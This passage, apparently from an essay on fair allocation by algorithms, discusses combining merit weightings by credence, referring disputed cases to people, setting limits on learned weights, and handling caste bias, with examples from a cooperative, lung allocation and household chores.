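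### Several weightings at once

A program can also keep several weightings and give each a credence, a number for how much confidence it has in that weighting. The credences add up to 1. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe how a program can use credences in moral theories to combine the theories' scores for each action. The same method works for merit weightings. Suppose a program without a cap on standing has to award one place on a course and has learned these credences:

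| Weights (work, need, standing) | Credence | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| **Average, weighted by credence** | | **0.36** | **0.345** | **0.295** |

Ana has the highest average by a narrow margin, and moving 0.05 of credence from the first weighting to the third would put Ben ahead. Each weighting favours a different person, so the average does not show how much the result depends on what counts as merit. The program could instead refer a case to people unless weightings with at least 80 percent of the credence give the same winner. It would refer this case, since the weighting that favours Ana has only half the credence. If all the credence were on weightings that put Ana first, the program could give her the place without asking, even if those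 weightings gave her different amounts of merit.

With food, the program can refer only the disputed part to people. Every weighting in the table gives Ana at least 22 kg, Ben at least 27 kg and Chloe at least 21 kg, so the program can hand out those 70 kg immediately and ask people how to divide the other 30 kg.

Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also depend on the situation. In their example, a small robot in a burning hospital must choose between saving a patient and saving a stock of insulin. A calculation of consequences favours the insulin, but only if the robot has correctly predicted that a military blockade will continue, so the robot should rely less on that calculation. A merit program could similarly rely less on hours when the time sheets are poor.

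But adjusting the credences separately for each option can make an option lose even when every weighting favours it. Suppose one weighting counts only hours and another only references. Ben scores 0.9 for hours and 0.3 for references, and Chloe scores 0.8 and 0.2, so both weightings favour Ben. Because his time sheets are unreliable, the program gives the hours weighting a credence of 0.1 for him but 0.5 for Chloe. His weighted average is 0.36 and hers is 0.5, so she gets the place. Szabo and Modgil show that a broad class of methods can produce such reversals, which they do not regard as necessarily wrong. They compare them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. But in a merit program, it would be better to find out how many hours Ben worked than to deny him the place because his records are bad.

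The decision to refer a case should therefore depend partly on whether more facts could settle the disagreement. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested a related idea on 1,000 comments from a collection of hate speech ratings. Five copies of a language model, each told to emphasise a different concern such as harm or free expression, decided whether to remove each comment. The paper proposed referring comments to people when the copies gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions, since such disagreements may be about values. A measure based on both reasons and conclusions correlated at 0.41 with disagreement among human raters, compared with 0.34 for one based only on the copies' votes. This is a modest improvement, and human disagreement can have causes other than values. The cooperative can still use the distinction between disagreements over facts and over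 values. Someone should first check any records that are in doubt, but if two weightings give different results from the same accurate records, only the members can settle the matter.

Referral also needs limits. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an example by Abel and colleagues in which a machine asks a companion whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. They object that if the companion answers "kill", the design makes killing the morally best action. Members who answer a referral should be able to choose between work and need, but not to introduce caste.

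### Who sets the limits

One objection is that somebody has to choose the limits, so the dispute over who has the authority to choose the weights becomes a dispute over who has the authority to choose the limits. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that has a fixed method of reasoning but learns from feedback which facts are moral reasons and which reasons take priority. If the robot ignores someone who has fallen into a river, a "moral judge" can teach it that a drowning person is a reason to attempt a rescue. Someone still has to designate the authority that acts as judge, such as a group of stakeholders.

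The objection is correct, but agreeing on limits is often easier than agreeing on weights. A member who wants work to weigh 0.5 and another who wants 0.7 can both accept a range from 0.4 to 0.8. Members can also set the limits before they know their own records and require a larger majority to change them. A few prohibitions, such as the one on caste, can rest on rights instead of votes, as explained in the discussion of cultural authority. A member who thinks standing should weigh 0.6 will still be dissatisfied. That member has lost a political argument, and the cooperative should present the cap as a decision it made and can reconsider, not as a technical necessity.

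### How wide the ranges should be

Very narrow ranges amount to predefined weights and very wide ones to free learning, so a critic could say that the hybrid only hides the choice between the two. Claure and colleagues' experiment included the narrow extreme, a guarantee of 50 percent of the turns for each of two players, which left the program nothing to decide.

But many limits are possible between the extremes, and people notice the difference. When the guarantee was 25 percent, weaker players rated their own number of turns as significantly less fair than stronger players did (3.97 against 4.82 on a seven-point scale). With guarantees of 33 or 50 percent, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. A designer can choose the width of a range by deciding how much learning should be able to change. The ranges in the food example let Ana's share vary by 18 kg, and the members can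 narrow the ranges if they consider that too much. If the learned weights stay at a limit for months, people should review the limit, because it may no longer reflect what members think.

### Excluded features that return

A banned feature can still influence decisions if a permitted feature is correlated with it. American transplant rules do not award points for wealth, but *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* points out that patients may register in more than one place, which benefits those who can afford to relocate. In the cooperative, neighbours who look down on Ben's caste may refuse to vote for him, and the weight on standing will then penalise him for his caste.

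A cap limits this damage. When standing has a weight of 0.2, it determines only 20 of the 100 kg, so prejudice in the votes cannot reduce Ben's share by more than 20 kg. The reviewers can also check whether members of different castes with the same hours and dependants get similar shares. This would require recording caste, which some members might reasonably refuse, so an outside auditor could hold that information separately. If the votes reflect little except caste, the cooperative should remove standing from the list.

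Hours are harder to deal with. If the person who assigns shifts gives Ben fewer because of his caste, his hours will be low, and a program that rewards work can hardly ignore hours. The minimum share helps him a little, but the cooperative needs to change how it assigns shifts.

### Matching the design to the stakes

The right balance between limits and learning depends on how much is at stake, whether people can reverse a mistake, and how much views differ from place to place. Allocating donated lungs calls for tight limits because a patient who is wrongly passed over may die, and nobody can take the lungs back from the recipient. The patients also share one national system, so a hospital that learned its own weights could treat its patients differently from equally ill patients elsewhere. The weights should therefore be single values or very narrow ranges, and people should change them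 only after simulations and public consultation. Learning can still help before the weights take effect. For example, *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) derived scores from past rankings of lung patients.

Chores are at the other extreme, because a household robot that gives someone an hour too much cleaning this week can give them an hour less next week. Families also differ in what they consider fair, and few would want a manufacturer to decide. *Fair Division of Chores with Budget Constraints* (2024) describes a family in which Alice has 5 hours a week for chores, Bob 10, Claire 7 and Dan 4. If there are 13 hours of chores, an equal split gives everyone 3.25 hours, which takes up most of Dan's time and about a third of Bob's. A split in proportion to available time gives Alice 2.5 hours,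 Bob 5, Claire 3.5 and Dan 2. Either could be fair, so the robot could start with one and learn from the family's corrections.

*Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to ask the people involved. In its experiment, a simulated robot assigned cookie-decorating tasks to pairs of workers. A fairness measure based on the workers' skills and preferences did not always match how fair participants felt the robot had been. With only six participants, this is weak evidence, but a family can easily check whether the same thing happens at home.

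Even a household needs a few limits. Nobody should get more chores than they have time for, and the parents' feedback should not automatically outweigh the teenagers'. The program should also apply the family's weights with a formula where it can, since telling a robot to put free time first may change little. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten models of the kind that robots use to interpret images and plan actions. When instructed to put a value ahead of the ones they normally favoured, the models chose the wrong action 80 percent of the time on average.

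The stakes should also determine when the program refers a decision to people. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026), which concerns content moderation, proposes referring high-risk cases to people even when all the automated judges agree. When the risk is low and referral is burdensome, the system should decide on its own and keep a record of the different explanations. A household robot, for example, should not consult the family about every unwashed pan.

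Wide ranges let each robot learn its own family's view when families differ from one another but each agrees internally. If the members of one family disagree, more learning will mostly reflect whoever gives the most feedback, so narrower ranges and more referrals make sense.

Learning weights within fixed ranges also requires enough feedback. Ana and Ben share their surplus only once a year, so discussing the weights at the annual meeting would be quicker than learning them from feedback.
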